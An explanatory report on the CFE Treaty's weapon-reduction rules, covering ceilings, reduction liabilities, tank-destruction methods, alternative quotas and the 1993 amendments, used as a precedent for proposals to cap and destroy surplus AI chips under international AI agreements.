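# The CFE Treaty's reduction rules as a precedent for eliminating surplus AI chips

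## What did the CFE Treaty limit, and why compare it with a limit on AI chips?

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, set equal ceilings on the main non-nuclear weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each keep in Europe. Sixteen NATO members and six Warsaw Pact members signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, as the Cold War was ending. States above their ceilings had 40 months, from July 1992 to November 1995, to remove the excess by methods listed in the treaty while foreign inspectors watched. Governments would face a similar job if they agreed to cap AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, at a level below what states and companies already own.

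The two alliances had been discussing force cuts in Central Europe since 1973 without reaching an agreement. In January 1989, both sides accepted a mandate for new negotiations, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*. These opened in Vienna that March and took twenty months. The treaty's preamble, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), commits the parties to a stable balance of forces at lower levels than before and, "as a matter of high priority", to eliminating the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action.

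The negotiators capped the equipment an army would need to seize territory quickly, rather than trying to regulate war plans. They reasoned that neither side could count on such an attack succeeding without a large advantage in that equipment. A separate agreement in 1992 covered soldiers, but it was binding only politically, not legally.

### Five categories and their ceilings

Diplomats called the weapons under the ceilings treaty-limited equipment. They fell into five categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The definitions rest largely on physical features that an inspector could check. A battle tank, for example, is a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through 360 degrees. Artillery must have a calibre of at least 100 millimetres. Armoured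 combat vehicles include troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles with a cannon, and vehicles lighter than a tank with a tank-sized gun.

A protocol to the treaty also lists the existing types by name, and as a rule every version of a listed type counted. Age made no difference, so a T-34, the Soviet tank of the Second World War, counted the same toward the ceiling as a modern T-80. Weapons still in the factory, in museums, in research use or awaiting export did not count.

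Article IV allowed each group of states up to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No single state could hold more than about a third of all the equipment in the area (13,300 in the case of tanks), a rule that in practice concerned the Soviet Union. Only 16,500 of each group's tanks could be with active units, and the rest had to be kept in fenced storage sites. Stored tanks still counted towards the 20,000, so a state could not meet its ceiling by putting surplus tanks in storage.

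All of this applied only inside the area of application, the parties' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. The area included islands as remote as the Azores and Novaya Zemlya but excluded south-eastern Turkey. American and Canadian weapons counted only if they were in Europe, and Soviet tanks east of the Urals did not count. The treaty also set tighter limits for smaller zones within the area, to keep either side from massing its forces in the middle. In the innermost zone (Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Benelux countries), each group could keep at most 7,500 tanks in active units.

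### From a ceiling to a reduction liability

A group ceiling gave no particular state anything to do until the allies had divided it among themselves. Each state therefore notified the others of its own maximum level in every category. The number it then had to remove was its reduction liability, and Article VIII of the text that the UK Foreign Office published sets the minimum by subtraction:

*liability ≥ (holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever is greater) − maximum level*

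Without the words "whichever is greater", a state could have lowered its liability by disposing of weapons informally after signing the treaty but before it entered into force. A state could lower its liability later only if another member of its group took over the weapons or the duty to reduce them, so the group's total stayed the same.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, a chapter from a history of the American inspection agency, reports that the Warsaw Pact states declared 33,191 tanks at signature. Their ceiling was 20,000, so they had to cut 13,191.

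| Category | Ceiling for each group | Warsaw Pact holdings | Warsaw Pact liability | NATO holdings | NATO liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 13,191 | 25,091 | 5,949 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 12,949 | 34,453 | 4,631 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 6,953 | 20,620 | 2,334 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 1,572 | 5,939 | 0 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,736 | 0 |

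Equal ceilings meant very unequal cuts. The Warsaw Pact's liability came to 34,665 items and NATO's to 12,914.

NATO's liabilities were also larger than the treaty's limits required. It had 25,091 tanks and needed to remove 5,091, but its members set their national levels lower than necessary and committed to removing 5,949. The gap was wider for artillery, where NATO committed to removing 2,334 pieces but needed to remove only 620. Most of the equipment on NATO's list had belonged to East Germany and passed to the Western side when Germany reunified in October 1990, which presumably made the extra cuts easier to accept.

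The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, before the treaty was in force. Eight of its successor states had territory in the treaty's area of application, but none of them had signed the treaty. They divided the Soviet weapons and ceilings among themselves at Tashkent in May 1992. The other parties went ahead with ratification on the understanding that the eight states' reduction liabilities would add up to the Soviet Union's.

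Problems of this kind went to the Joint Consultative Group, a standing body in Vienna on which every party has a seat. It meets regularly twice a year, in confidence and under a rotating chair, and any party can call an extra session. The group settles disputes about compliance, resolves ambiguities in the text, answers technical questions and updates the lists of weapon types. It decides by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection, so a single state can block a decision. The group can approve minor technical changes on its own, but anything larger needs a formal amendment that all the parties accept.

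Countries destroyed approximately 50,000 weapon systems in the treaty's early years, according to the *Joint Consultative Group* page of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Those weapons are still gone, although the treaty's ceilings now bind hardly any countries. Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and the NATO allies responded by suspending their own obligations (Giveh and Kimball, 2023, *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*). In December 2025, Kazakhstan notified the Dutch government, the treaty's depositary, that it was also suspending its participation.

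### What an AI chip is

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the vast numbers of simple calculations needed to train and run large AI models. The finished product is an assembly, not the single piece of silicon that the word "chip" suggests.

The central part of an AI chip is the logic die, a piece of silicon whose transistors do the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory store data and feed it to the logic die quickly. Each stack consists of a base die with layers of memory dies on top, up to 16 dies in all, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by one of the three companies that make this memory. The logic die and memory stacks sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring that connects them. Together these parts form the package, which is what most people count as an AI chip.

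Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory, rather than the logic die, made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading American AI chips by the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024. Packages also differ a good deal in die size and memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as a limitation of simple chip counts.

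The drafters of a cap on AI chips would have to decide whether to count dies, packages, boards, servers or racks. Nvidia, the American chip designer, calls its AI chips GPUs. In its Vera Rubin line, each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory and, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains, two logic dies. Two GPUs and one ordinary processor make up what Nvidia calls a superchip, and a full rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors.

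The last part is the interconnect, the high-speed links that let many chips work on one task. A model with a trillion parameters (the numerical values it learns in training) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing it fills the memory of seven Rubin GPUs, and training it takes far more.

The links get slower with distance. According to Nvidia, a Rubin GPU exchanges data with its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), with the other GPUs in its rack at 3 TB/s, and with the network beyond the rack at 0.45 TB/s. Tom's Hardware describes the links within the rack as fast enough for its 72 GPUs to behave as a single accelerator. A chip without its interconnect can still calculate, but it contributes much less to a large training run.

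### A cap below what already exists

The case for limiting chips resembles the case for limiting tanks. Developing the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and outsiders can count chips more easily than they can observe research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement based on this reasoning. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI beyond human ability. The draft would bar anyone from keeping a concentration of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022. The unit measures computing power, so a newer, faster chip counts as several, whereas the CFE Treaty did not weight weapons in this way.

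Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, one Rubin GPU does roughly the work of four H100s. Four Rubin GPUs would therefore reach the limit of sixteen H100s, and one full rack would be about eighteen times the limit. A great many existing owners would exceed the limit on the day it took effect. Scher and colleagues would deal with this mainly by chip consolidation, which means gathering the chips into declared, monitored data centres.

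An agreement could go further and cap the total computing power a state owns, wherever the chips are. The state's reduction liability would then be its holdings minus its ceiling, as under the CFE Treaty. For example, suppose a state owns computing power equal to five million H100s and accepts a ceiling of three million. Its reduction liability is two million H100-equivalents, and the chips that make up that amount are surplus chips.

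Negotiators of a cap on AI chips would have to decide which methods remove a chip from the count, how long owners have to complete the reductions, and whether owners may keep chips they convert to a permitted use. The CFE negotiators agreed on a short list of methods that ranged from destruction to static display, a period of 40 months, and a limited right to convert tanks and armoured vehicles for civilian use.

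AI chips are very different from the weapons the treaty limited. A tank weighs tens of tonnes, belongs to an army and can serve for decades, whereas an AI chip fits in two hands, usually belongs to a company that earns money from it, and is out of date within a few years. A single 100-megawatt data centre of Nvidia's current design holds about 40,000 GPUs, more than all the tanks the Warsaw Pact declared in 1990.

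## Who has proposed removing AI chips by agreement, and what do the proposals say about how?

The most detailed proposals for an international agreement on AI would leave existing chips intact and put them under inspection. Shorter proposals, mostly from online debates, would have states destroy a large share of their chips, but their supporters have not worked out which methods of destruction would count.

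### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025, and its fifth article covers chips. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a group of chips that share a site, are linked by networks faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. A group with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes) is also a covered cluster, even if it calculates more slowly. The drafters added this memory rule to hinder training runs spread over many small sites.

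Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find every such cluster on its territory and bring it into a facility declared to a new technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are and stay privately owned, and inspectors would visit them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Governments would also file a register of the type, number and location of these chips, with serial numbers where available. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

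The harder problem is how to take chips off the register, because an owner could report a thousand chips as broken and then install them somewhere else. To prevent this, the draft treats "broken, defective, surplus, or otherwise decommissioned" chips as working chips until the technical body has arranged for their destruction to be certified. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision, presumably because nobody could later tell a chip destroyed in private from a hidden one. They also may not salvage or resell parts without permission, which would cost them money because the memory in a chip is valuable.

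Owners would have to use methods of destruction that the technical body had approved, but the draft does not list any. A note in brackets leaves the details to an annex, which the drafters have not written. The CFE Treaty's reduction protocol is an example of such an annex. It set out what a state had to do to each kind of weapon before it stopped counting toward the treaty's limits.

The draft also sets no ceiling on the total number of chips a state may own, so no state would have a reduction liability in the CFE sense. "Surplus" here seems to mean chips that an owner no longer wants. The destruction rules are meant to keep the register accurate, and a state that never retired a chip would never have to use them.

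### The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book in 2025 arguing that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has nearly the same article on chips. It has the same threshold, 120-day period and destruction certificates, and again leaves the methods to an annex.

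The two texts differ on who would approve those methods. The book's draft gives the job to an international agency under a 15-state council that takes most decisions by majority. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would make up the initial council, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. That veto makes this arrangement the closer of the two to the CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group.

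Under the book's treaty, states would destroy chips only after other measures had failed. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. If the council found a violation, it could require the state to give up hardware. As a last resort, another state could seize the chips or destroy them by military force, normally after trying sanctions and similar pressure. The commentary on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that gathering chips together would make them easier to destroy if a state kept violating the treaty. Scher and colleagues changed "destroy" to "disable" in the corresponding passage.

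The book's commentary favors consolidation because today's chips lack security features that would let outsiders monitor them remotely. It calls consolidation the only feasible option at present "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles of AI chips". Citing a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues, it says that features that could resist a competent state would probably take two to five years to develop. It estimates that owners could then retrofit existing chips within one or two years, provided inspectors were already tracking them.

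The threshold is a compromise, because a lower one would be safer but harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the amount of training at which monitoring begins under the treaty, and about two years to reach the amount it prohibits. According to the commentary, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The proposed threshold was still changing in 2025. In a talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) put it at eight H100s.

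The commentary also suggests working in stages. Governments might declare and centralise every data centre above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Staging would match the pace at which intelligence services could find smaller sites, but it would also give states more time to hide chips.

### A simpler deal: each side destroys a fraction

People who work on AI safety have discussed a much simpler deal online, in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached an agreed level of capability. Supporters accept that a well-executed comprehensive agreement would be better, because surviving chips could do safety research or ordinary economic work. But it is much easier to check that a chip no longer exists than to check that a working chip is not advancing AI capabilities.

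Each government would still need to know roughly how many chips the other had. The proposal's defenders argue that an estimate within 5 percent would be enough for a minimal version of the deal, and that intelligence agencies could probably produce one. They do not expect states to start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records should exist for most of the stock.

Critics reply that published estimates are much further apart. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and Bloomberg differ by 50 percent on how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei made in 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations used a deliberately aggressive assumption of 800,000, which it described as double the highest public estimate. Critics also doubt that intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Governments could open their manufacturers'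 records to each other, but China and the United States might not trust documents prepared by each other's companies. Larger cuts make the problem worse, because uncounted chips become a larger share of the chips that remain.

A disagreement over one company's output in one year does not imply an equally large error in the estimate of a country's whole stock, but 5 percent still looks optimistic unless inspectors can visit factories and compare factory records with the chips in data centres.

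If one country has five million chips and the other has one million, halving both stocks preserves the five-to-one ratio, while a CFE-style equal ceiling of one million would require only the first country to make cuts. The country with more chips would therefore tend to prefer fractional cuts, and the country with fewer would tend to prefer a ceiling.

### Proposals from 2026

The most prominent plan of 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also keeps the chips. Released in July, it describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls its recommended course Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group, according to Semafor.

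Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan's text, says that the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and put both into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes that each side might use the remaining 1.5 percent to train a secret military AI, and calculates that doing so would take more than a decade to give that side a decisive advantage.

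Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes one restriction Plan A does place on chips, a limit on how fast companies may deploy new computing power, with governments auctioning the permits. This would slow the growth of the stock without requiring anyone to give up chips they already own.

The plan also provides for "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one side breaks the deal, the computing power covered by it can be disabled or destroyed before that side gains a decisive lead. The threat is meant to deter violations, and no chips would be removed under it as long as both sides complied. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether it would work fast enough. If detecting a violation took several days, the violator might copy out its AI models and research findings just before losing its data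 centres, and so have a head start in rebuilding.

The proposal closest to a large agreed cut came from a critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040*. The critic proposed that China, the United States and its allies destroy a large part of their existing chips, along with the factories that make advanced chips, the most advanced lithography machines, and the equipment for building those machines. The companies' expert teams would disperse. The critic estimated that if the agreement later collapsed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading AI models again. Another participant preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power and thought that these alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Neither gave a numerical ceiling or a procedure for destroying chips.

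Other proposals would build the controls into the chips. *5 Plan A Scenarios* (2026), by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, considers chips with built-in monitoring and remote off switches. It concedes that there is no good answer for existing chips, which governments might still have to collect.

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of limit, which would restrict how capable AI systems may become but would not cap the number of chips anyone owns.

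### Destruction or monitored storage?

The best argument for destruction is that its effects outlast the agreement. Monitored chips remain on the territory of the state that owns them, and a government that expelled the inspectors would have working data centres the same day. Scher and colleagues accept this as a weakness of their draft. They write that if states dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build both. They chose to keep the chips so that the agreement would be politically viable and existing AI could stay in use, and they rely on verification and enforcement to stop a violator in time.

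Arms control agreements can end. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. When Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty, it could not recover the tanks it had destroyed, but it could have immediately reused any it had kept in monitored storage.

Destruction also needs less supervision, because an inspector only has to witness it once, while someone has to monitor a working chip for as long as it works. In the August 2025 talk, Scher described research on verifying how chips are used as early-stage and said that the researchers were "not totally sure what to do". Switching chips off under seal would avoid the need to verify their use, but inspectors would still have to keep returning.

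The first argument against destroying AI chips is that even old ones can do useful civilian work, which would be permanently lost. The industry is also far larger than those that earlier agreements restricted. Scher compared the market for the ozone-depleting chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, about $10 billion at the time, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Comparing sales with stock market value exaggerates the gap, but it is still very large.

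The critic of *AI 2040* thought dismantling the industry would cost investors at most about twice as much as Plan A, since Plan A would itself cause a crash. Another participant objected that delaying very rapid growth by a century is more than twice as bad as delaying it by ten years. The critic conceded the point about long-run losses but maintained that Plan A's initial crash would be 30 to 50 percent as large as the one from dismantling the industry.

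Destroying chips would also achieve little if factories kept replacing them, which is why the critic wanted the factories gone too. Under a ceiling, new chips would instead count toward the limit, so an owner at the limit could add one only by removing another. Inspectors would then have to track production as well as destruction.

The most serious objection is that a state could hide chips. In its reply to the critic, the AI Futures Project argued that a secret site with 100,000 chips would give little advantage if the world had plenty of monitored computing power, but might give a large one if most of the world's chips had been destroyed. The critic answered that chips probably fail after about five years of use and that a secret project could not replace them, and put the chance of spies discovering such a project at over 70 percent. The AI Futures Project did not think the answer was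 obvious either way.

Consolidation and destruction are less opposed than this debate suggests, because both would need a register of chips, inspections and control over transfers. Governments cannot supervise the destruction of chips they have not found. They could consolidate first, then destroy the chips above a ceiling and monitor the rest. The CFE Treaty likewise combined reductions with storage.

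### The treaties these proposals cite

Scher and colleagues look for a precedent for nearly every article of their draft. For limits below what states already have, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. For declaring and inspecting chips, they cite START again, other American-Soviet nuclear agreements, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites many of the same agreements. Astral Codex Ten mentions START, New START and the Iran deal, and participants in the debate over destroying a fraction of chips also suggested the two START treaties.

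None of these lists includes the CFE Treaty, although in some ways it is a closer match for AI chips. START limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, while the CFE Treaty covered tens of thousands of items across many countries. A surplus warhead also has little peacetime value apart from its uranium, which can fuel power plants. Some CFE equipment could still do useful civilian work, so the negotiators had to decide what an owner could keep.

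## Which ways of removing a weapon did the treaty accept?

The CFE Treaty's rules for removing weapons are in its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (the Protocol on Reduction), which in places specifies where a single cut must go. Destruction was the main option. States could also display a few surplus weapons, use them as targets on firing ranges or train ground crews on them, and they could claim credit for weapons lost in accidents. Article VIII of the treaty (text from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies) allowed states to reach their ceilings "only by means of reduction" under the listed rules, so a state that scrapped tanks in its own way got no credit for them.

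### Rules for every weapon

Any one of the listed methods was enough, and a state could choose a different one each time. It could also choose its own tools. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, an American commentary on the protocol, a state could blow up a tank with plastic explosive or with TNT, as long as the damage met the standard.

The detailed steps served a general requirement that states reduce their weapons "so as to preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes", unless the protocol made an exception. The American commentary treats this requirement as critical because it gave the parties a general standard to rely on when they disagreed about whether a state had followed the steps properly.

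Each weapon had to arrive at the reduction site as a "complete assembly". For a tank, this meant the hull, the turret and the main gun, including the gun's tube, breech (the rear end, where the crew loads the shell) and trunnions (the pivots on which the gun tilts). Other parts could be missing, but these had to be joined together. Without this rule, a state could have gathered parts from derelict tanks, presented them as surplus tanks it had already taken apart, and kept the real ones.

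The US Congress's audit office reported that a former Warsaw Pact state claimed to have reduced 43 tanks but did not show them as complete assemblies. The NATO inspectors could not tell whether they were looking at disassembled tanks or spare parts (GAO, 1993).

A weapon could count towards a state's reductions only if the state had declared it present in the area of application when it signed the treaty. According to *Article VI*, a companion analysis of the treaty's main articles, this stopped states from importing decrepit equipment and destroying it instead of their surplus. A weapon still counted against the treaty's limits until the state had finished the reduction procedure and notified the other parties.

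States could keep any part the rules did not name. *Reductions*, another chapter from the history of the American inspection agency, gives communication systems as an example. Workers had to remove the equipment that operated a tank's weapons before they cut up the hull, but the protocol did not require them to destroy that equipment. For aircraft, a state had to present only the fuselage, because several governments insisted on salvaging the wings. States could use these parts in the weapons they were keeping, which made reduction somewhat less wasteful. The negotiators did not let states keep major components such as turrets, which an army might have used to build new tanks.

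### Four ways to destroy a tank

Most states cut their surplus tanks apart, usually with torches. The protocol's term for this is severing. After removing the turret and the equipment that operated the weapons, workers had to disable the gun in three places:

- They welded the breech shut at two or more points, or cut through one side of the heavy ring that holds it.
- They cut the gun tube in two no more than 100 millimetres from that ring.
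- They cut through one of the two trunnions and its mount in the turret.

Workers also cut two segments, each spanning at least 60 degrees and at least 200 millimetres deep, from the rim of the hull opening in which the turret turns. They then cut a section out of each side of the hull around the opening for the final drive, the gearing that passes the engine's power to the track.

Explosive demolition required setting off four charges simultaneously, one in the gun, one in the turret, and one on each side of the hull's armour. The blast had to crack and distort the hull and turret, split the gun tube, and damage the gun's mount too badly for it to hold another tube. It also had to wreck the breech and at least one of the points where the road wheels attach. NATO countries looked for a cheap way to do all this, but their tests went poorly.

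A state could instead crush the tank, which the protocol calls deformation. Workers disabled the gun in much the same way as for severing, then pressed the hull and turret until each was at least 20 percent narrower. Unlike severing, deformation did not require them to cut out the final drives or the rim of the turret opening.

The treaty allowed states to destroy a tank by smashing it. A crane dropped a heavy steel wrecking ball on the tank until the hull had cracked in at least three places and the turret in at least one. The blows also had to break a trunnion and its mount, visibly deform the breech ring, and crack or bend the gun tube.

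The rules for armoured combat vehicles followed the same pattern, although the original protocol did not let states crush them. A troop carrier with only a machine gun needed much less work than an infantry fighting vehicle with a cannon, and the state could keep the carrier's small turret.

### Why these parts?

According to the American commentary, the aim was to remove a tank's firepower, mobility and armour protection. Destroying a single part would seldom have been enough, because armies keep spares. Artillery is the clearest case, since some guns have replaceable tubes. A state that destroyed only the tube could have fitted a new one to the old breech, so the negotiators required states to destroy both.

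The same reasoning probably explains why the tank rules concentrate on the hull and turret. Mechanics can replace an engine in the field, but a hull that has lost its final drive mountings and part of its turret ring needs major structural repairs. Those would require a well-equipped workshop and might cost more than the old tank was worth.

The negotiators also chose damage that inspectors could see or measure. An inspector could use a tape measure to check the distance from a cut to the breech ring or the width of a crushed hull. Where the protocol gives no measurement, it often requires visible damage, such as a "visibly cracked or bent" gun tube. Nobody had to test whether the gun could still fire, and an inspector who arrived after the work could examine the remains.

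The treaty's precise instructions made inspections simpler, but they also required states to make cuts that might not have been necessary to disable the weapon. Each extra cut through thick armour added a good deal of labour for a state with thousands of tanks.

### Artillery, aircraft and helicopters

For a towed gun, workers disabled the breech, cut the tube and one trunnion, and cut the trails (the legs that brace the gun on the ground) in half. For a small mortar, they only had to bend the tube visibly near the middle and fold the base plate by at least 45 degrees.

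A state could eliminate an aircraft by cutting the fuselage into three parts, with one cut just in front of the cockpit and another in the area of the wings, or by compressing the fuselage until its height, width or length had shrunk by at least 30 percent. The cuts could not follow the factory joints, because mechanics might have been able to put the pieces back together.

Workers could eliminate a helicopter by cutting off the tail and destroying at least two of the transmission mounts. They could also use explosives to cut the fuselage in two through the transmission area, or compress it by 30 percent, as with an aircraft. States could keep the rotor blades and engines, because the protocol required the destruction of only the fuselage and its transmission mounts.

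### Display, targets, training and accidents

Under the protocol, states could destroy weapons at a reduction site or use several capped alternatives. They could also convert a limited number to civilian use, and reclassify some trainer aircraft and helicopters so that they no longer counted.

A state could remove weapons by putting them on **static display**, up to 1 percent of its ceiling in each category or eight items, whichever was greater. Workers first had to make the fuel tanks unusable. They then had to either remove the engine and transmission and damage the mounts, or fill the engine compartment with concrete or resin. They also had to weld large guns in place so that nobody could turn or raise them. Outside this quota, a state could keep two working examples of each type for museums.

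**Ground targets.** A state could use tanks and armoured combat vehicles as targets on firing ranges, up to 2.5 percent of its ceiling for each category, along with up to 50 self-propelled guns. Before a tank went to the range, workers had to disable its breech, cut through a trunnion and cut out both final drives. This left the tank close to destroyed, although the gun tube and the rim of the turret opening could stay intact.

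The treaty let states convert combat aircraft and attack helicopters for ground instruction, up to 5 percent of their ceiling for each. They could cut a combat aircraft's fuselage in two, or remove its weapons and tail fin and fill all but one of its fuel tanks with concrete or resin. The remaining tank presumably let mechanics practise with a running engine.

**Target drones.** Each state could fly up to 200 of its combat aircraft as pilotless targets and shoot them down. The negotiators could not agree on a right to inspect this, so they capped the number instead. The state had to notify the others of each loss and send documentary evidence within 90 days.

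A state could count weapons destroyed by accident toward its required reductions, up to 1.5 percent of the ceiling in each category. It had to report an accident within seven days and provide evidence, such as an investigation report, within 90 days. The drafters did not insist on photographs, because many aircraft crash at sea. Accidental destruction was the only kind of reduction for which a state could claim credit before the treaty entered into force. The rule still caused disputes. GAO found that two states had reported crashes late and still wanted credit for the aircraft.

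Display did less damage to a tank than the other alternatives, since the hull, turret and gun tube could stay in one piece. That may be why its percentage was the lowest.

### How far could a state get without destroying anything?

A state with a ceiling of 10,000 tanks could place 100 on display, use 250 as ground targets and claim up to 150 accidental losses, or 500 altogether. If it had 10,500 tanks, it could in principle meet its whole reduction liability without using any of the four methods of destruction. If it had 15,000, those 500 would cover only a tenth of its liability.

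The difference arises because the quotas were shares of the ceiling a state had notified at signature, and not of the number it had to cut. For tanks, the quotas add up to 5 percent of the ceiling, so leaving aside rounding and the minimum of eight display items:

*largest share of the liability met by these alternatives = 0.05 × ceiling ÷ liability*

A result above 1 means that the alternatives could cover everything. Koulik and Kokoski (1991), in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, list the ceilings and planned cuts of every signatory, using figures that the governments exchanged in February 1991. Applying the quotas to some of them gives these results for tanks:

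| State | Ceiling | Tanks to cut | Display | Targets | Accidents | Total allowed | Share of cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 2,795 | 28 | 27 | 69 | 41 | 137 | all |
| France | 1,306 | 37 | 13 | 32 | 19 | 64 | all |
| United Kingdom | 1,015 | 183 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 50 | 27% |
| Soviet Union | 13,150 | 7,575 | 131 | 328 | 197 | 656 | 9% |
| Germany | 4,166 | 2,834 | 41 | 104 | 62 | 207 | 7% |

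No government can plan on losing tanks by accident, so the usable quotas were smaller than these totals. France could still have made all 37 of its required cuts through display and targets, which together could have covered 45 tanks. Germany had to cut about 77 times as many tanks as France, but its quotas were only about three times as large.

These figures show what the rules permitted, not necessarily what governments did. Britain could have used the alternatives for up to 50 tanks, but in June 1994 a minister told Parliament that the country was committed to destroying all 183 of the tanks it had to remove. The army had just destroyed 37 of them at its Castlemartin range, according to Hansard (1994), the parliamentary record.

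For tanks, this leniency toward states with small liabilities did little harm because it applied to only a few dozen vehicles in countries like France and Turkey. Workers still had to disable any tanks that were put on display or sent to firing ranges. The states with the largest surpluses had to destroy most of theirs or use the separate quota for conversion.

The Soviet Union had to cut 1,461 combat aircraft. Its ceiling of 5,150 would have allowed it to use 257 of them for ground instruction, put 51 on display, shoot down 200 as target drones and count 77 lost in accidents. Those 585 aircraft would have made up 40 percent of the cut.

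The negotiators based the quotas on each state's ceiling rather than its liability, which favoured states with high ceilings and small cuts. Quotas set as a percentage of liability would have required every state to destroy roughly the same share of its surplus. Using ceilings had the practical advantage that a state's quotas stayed the same if its liability later changed.

### How states added new methods

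The protocol let any state propose a new method, which became valid once the Joint Consultative Group approved it. States with many weapons to remove had asked for this clause because they feared the agreed procedures would be burdensome. Other states wanted to require the group's approval so that a cheaper method would still have to make the weapon unusable.

Complaints began within weeks after the treaty entered into force in July 1992. In December, Ukraine, Russia, Germany and Belarus asked the group to consider cheaper procedures, according to *Cost of TLE Reductions*, also from the inspection agency's history. (TLE stands for treaty-limited equipment.) The following April, Russia invited observers from the other parties to a military base outside Saint Petersburg. Russian warrant officers showed that disabling the drive on one side of a tank, instead of both, made it useless for combat,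 and that partial cuts could disable the gun and turret ring.

The Joint Consultative Group (1993) approved additional procedures on 11 May, about five months after the request. States could still use the original methods, but they now had easier options for almost every cut:

| Part of the tank | Original requirement | Options added in May 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Breech | Weld the block to the ring, or cut the ring | Weld the wedge to the block, or cut a slot along at least half of one side of the block |
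| Gun tube | Cut in two within 100 mm of the breech ring | Cut in two within 200 mm, or cut a slot at least 150 mm long within 1,000 mm |
| Turret opening | Remove two segments of the rim | Remove one segment, or cut away the top of the hull from the front to the back of the opening |
| Final drives | Cut out both sides | Cut out one side, or cut a section at least 800 mm long from the middle of the hull, leaving three or more large pieces |

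The group also loosened the rules for explosives. The original protocol specified where to put each charge on a tank and required them all to go off together. Under the new procedure, workers only had to place charges inside and outside the tank and achieve the listed damage. They could also blow up the hull, turret and gun separately. In exchange, the explosion had to destroy the engine mounting area, which the original procedure had not mentioned.

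The May decision allowed similar shortcuts for armoured combat vehicles and added crushing as a method. To crush a vehicle, workers had to compress its hull at three or more points, reducing the height or width there by at least 20 percent.

These changes probably made the weapons easier to repair than a tank cut up under the original rules. A tank with one final drive cut out can still do little more than turn in circles, and a gun with a slot near the breech cannot safely contain the pressure of a shot. The state that gave the demonstration stood to save money, but observers from the other parties had watched it, and any one of those parties could have blocked the decision. The requirement to prevent restoration for military purposes also stayed in force.

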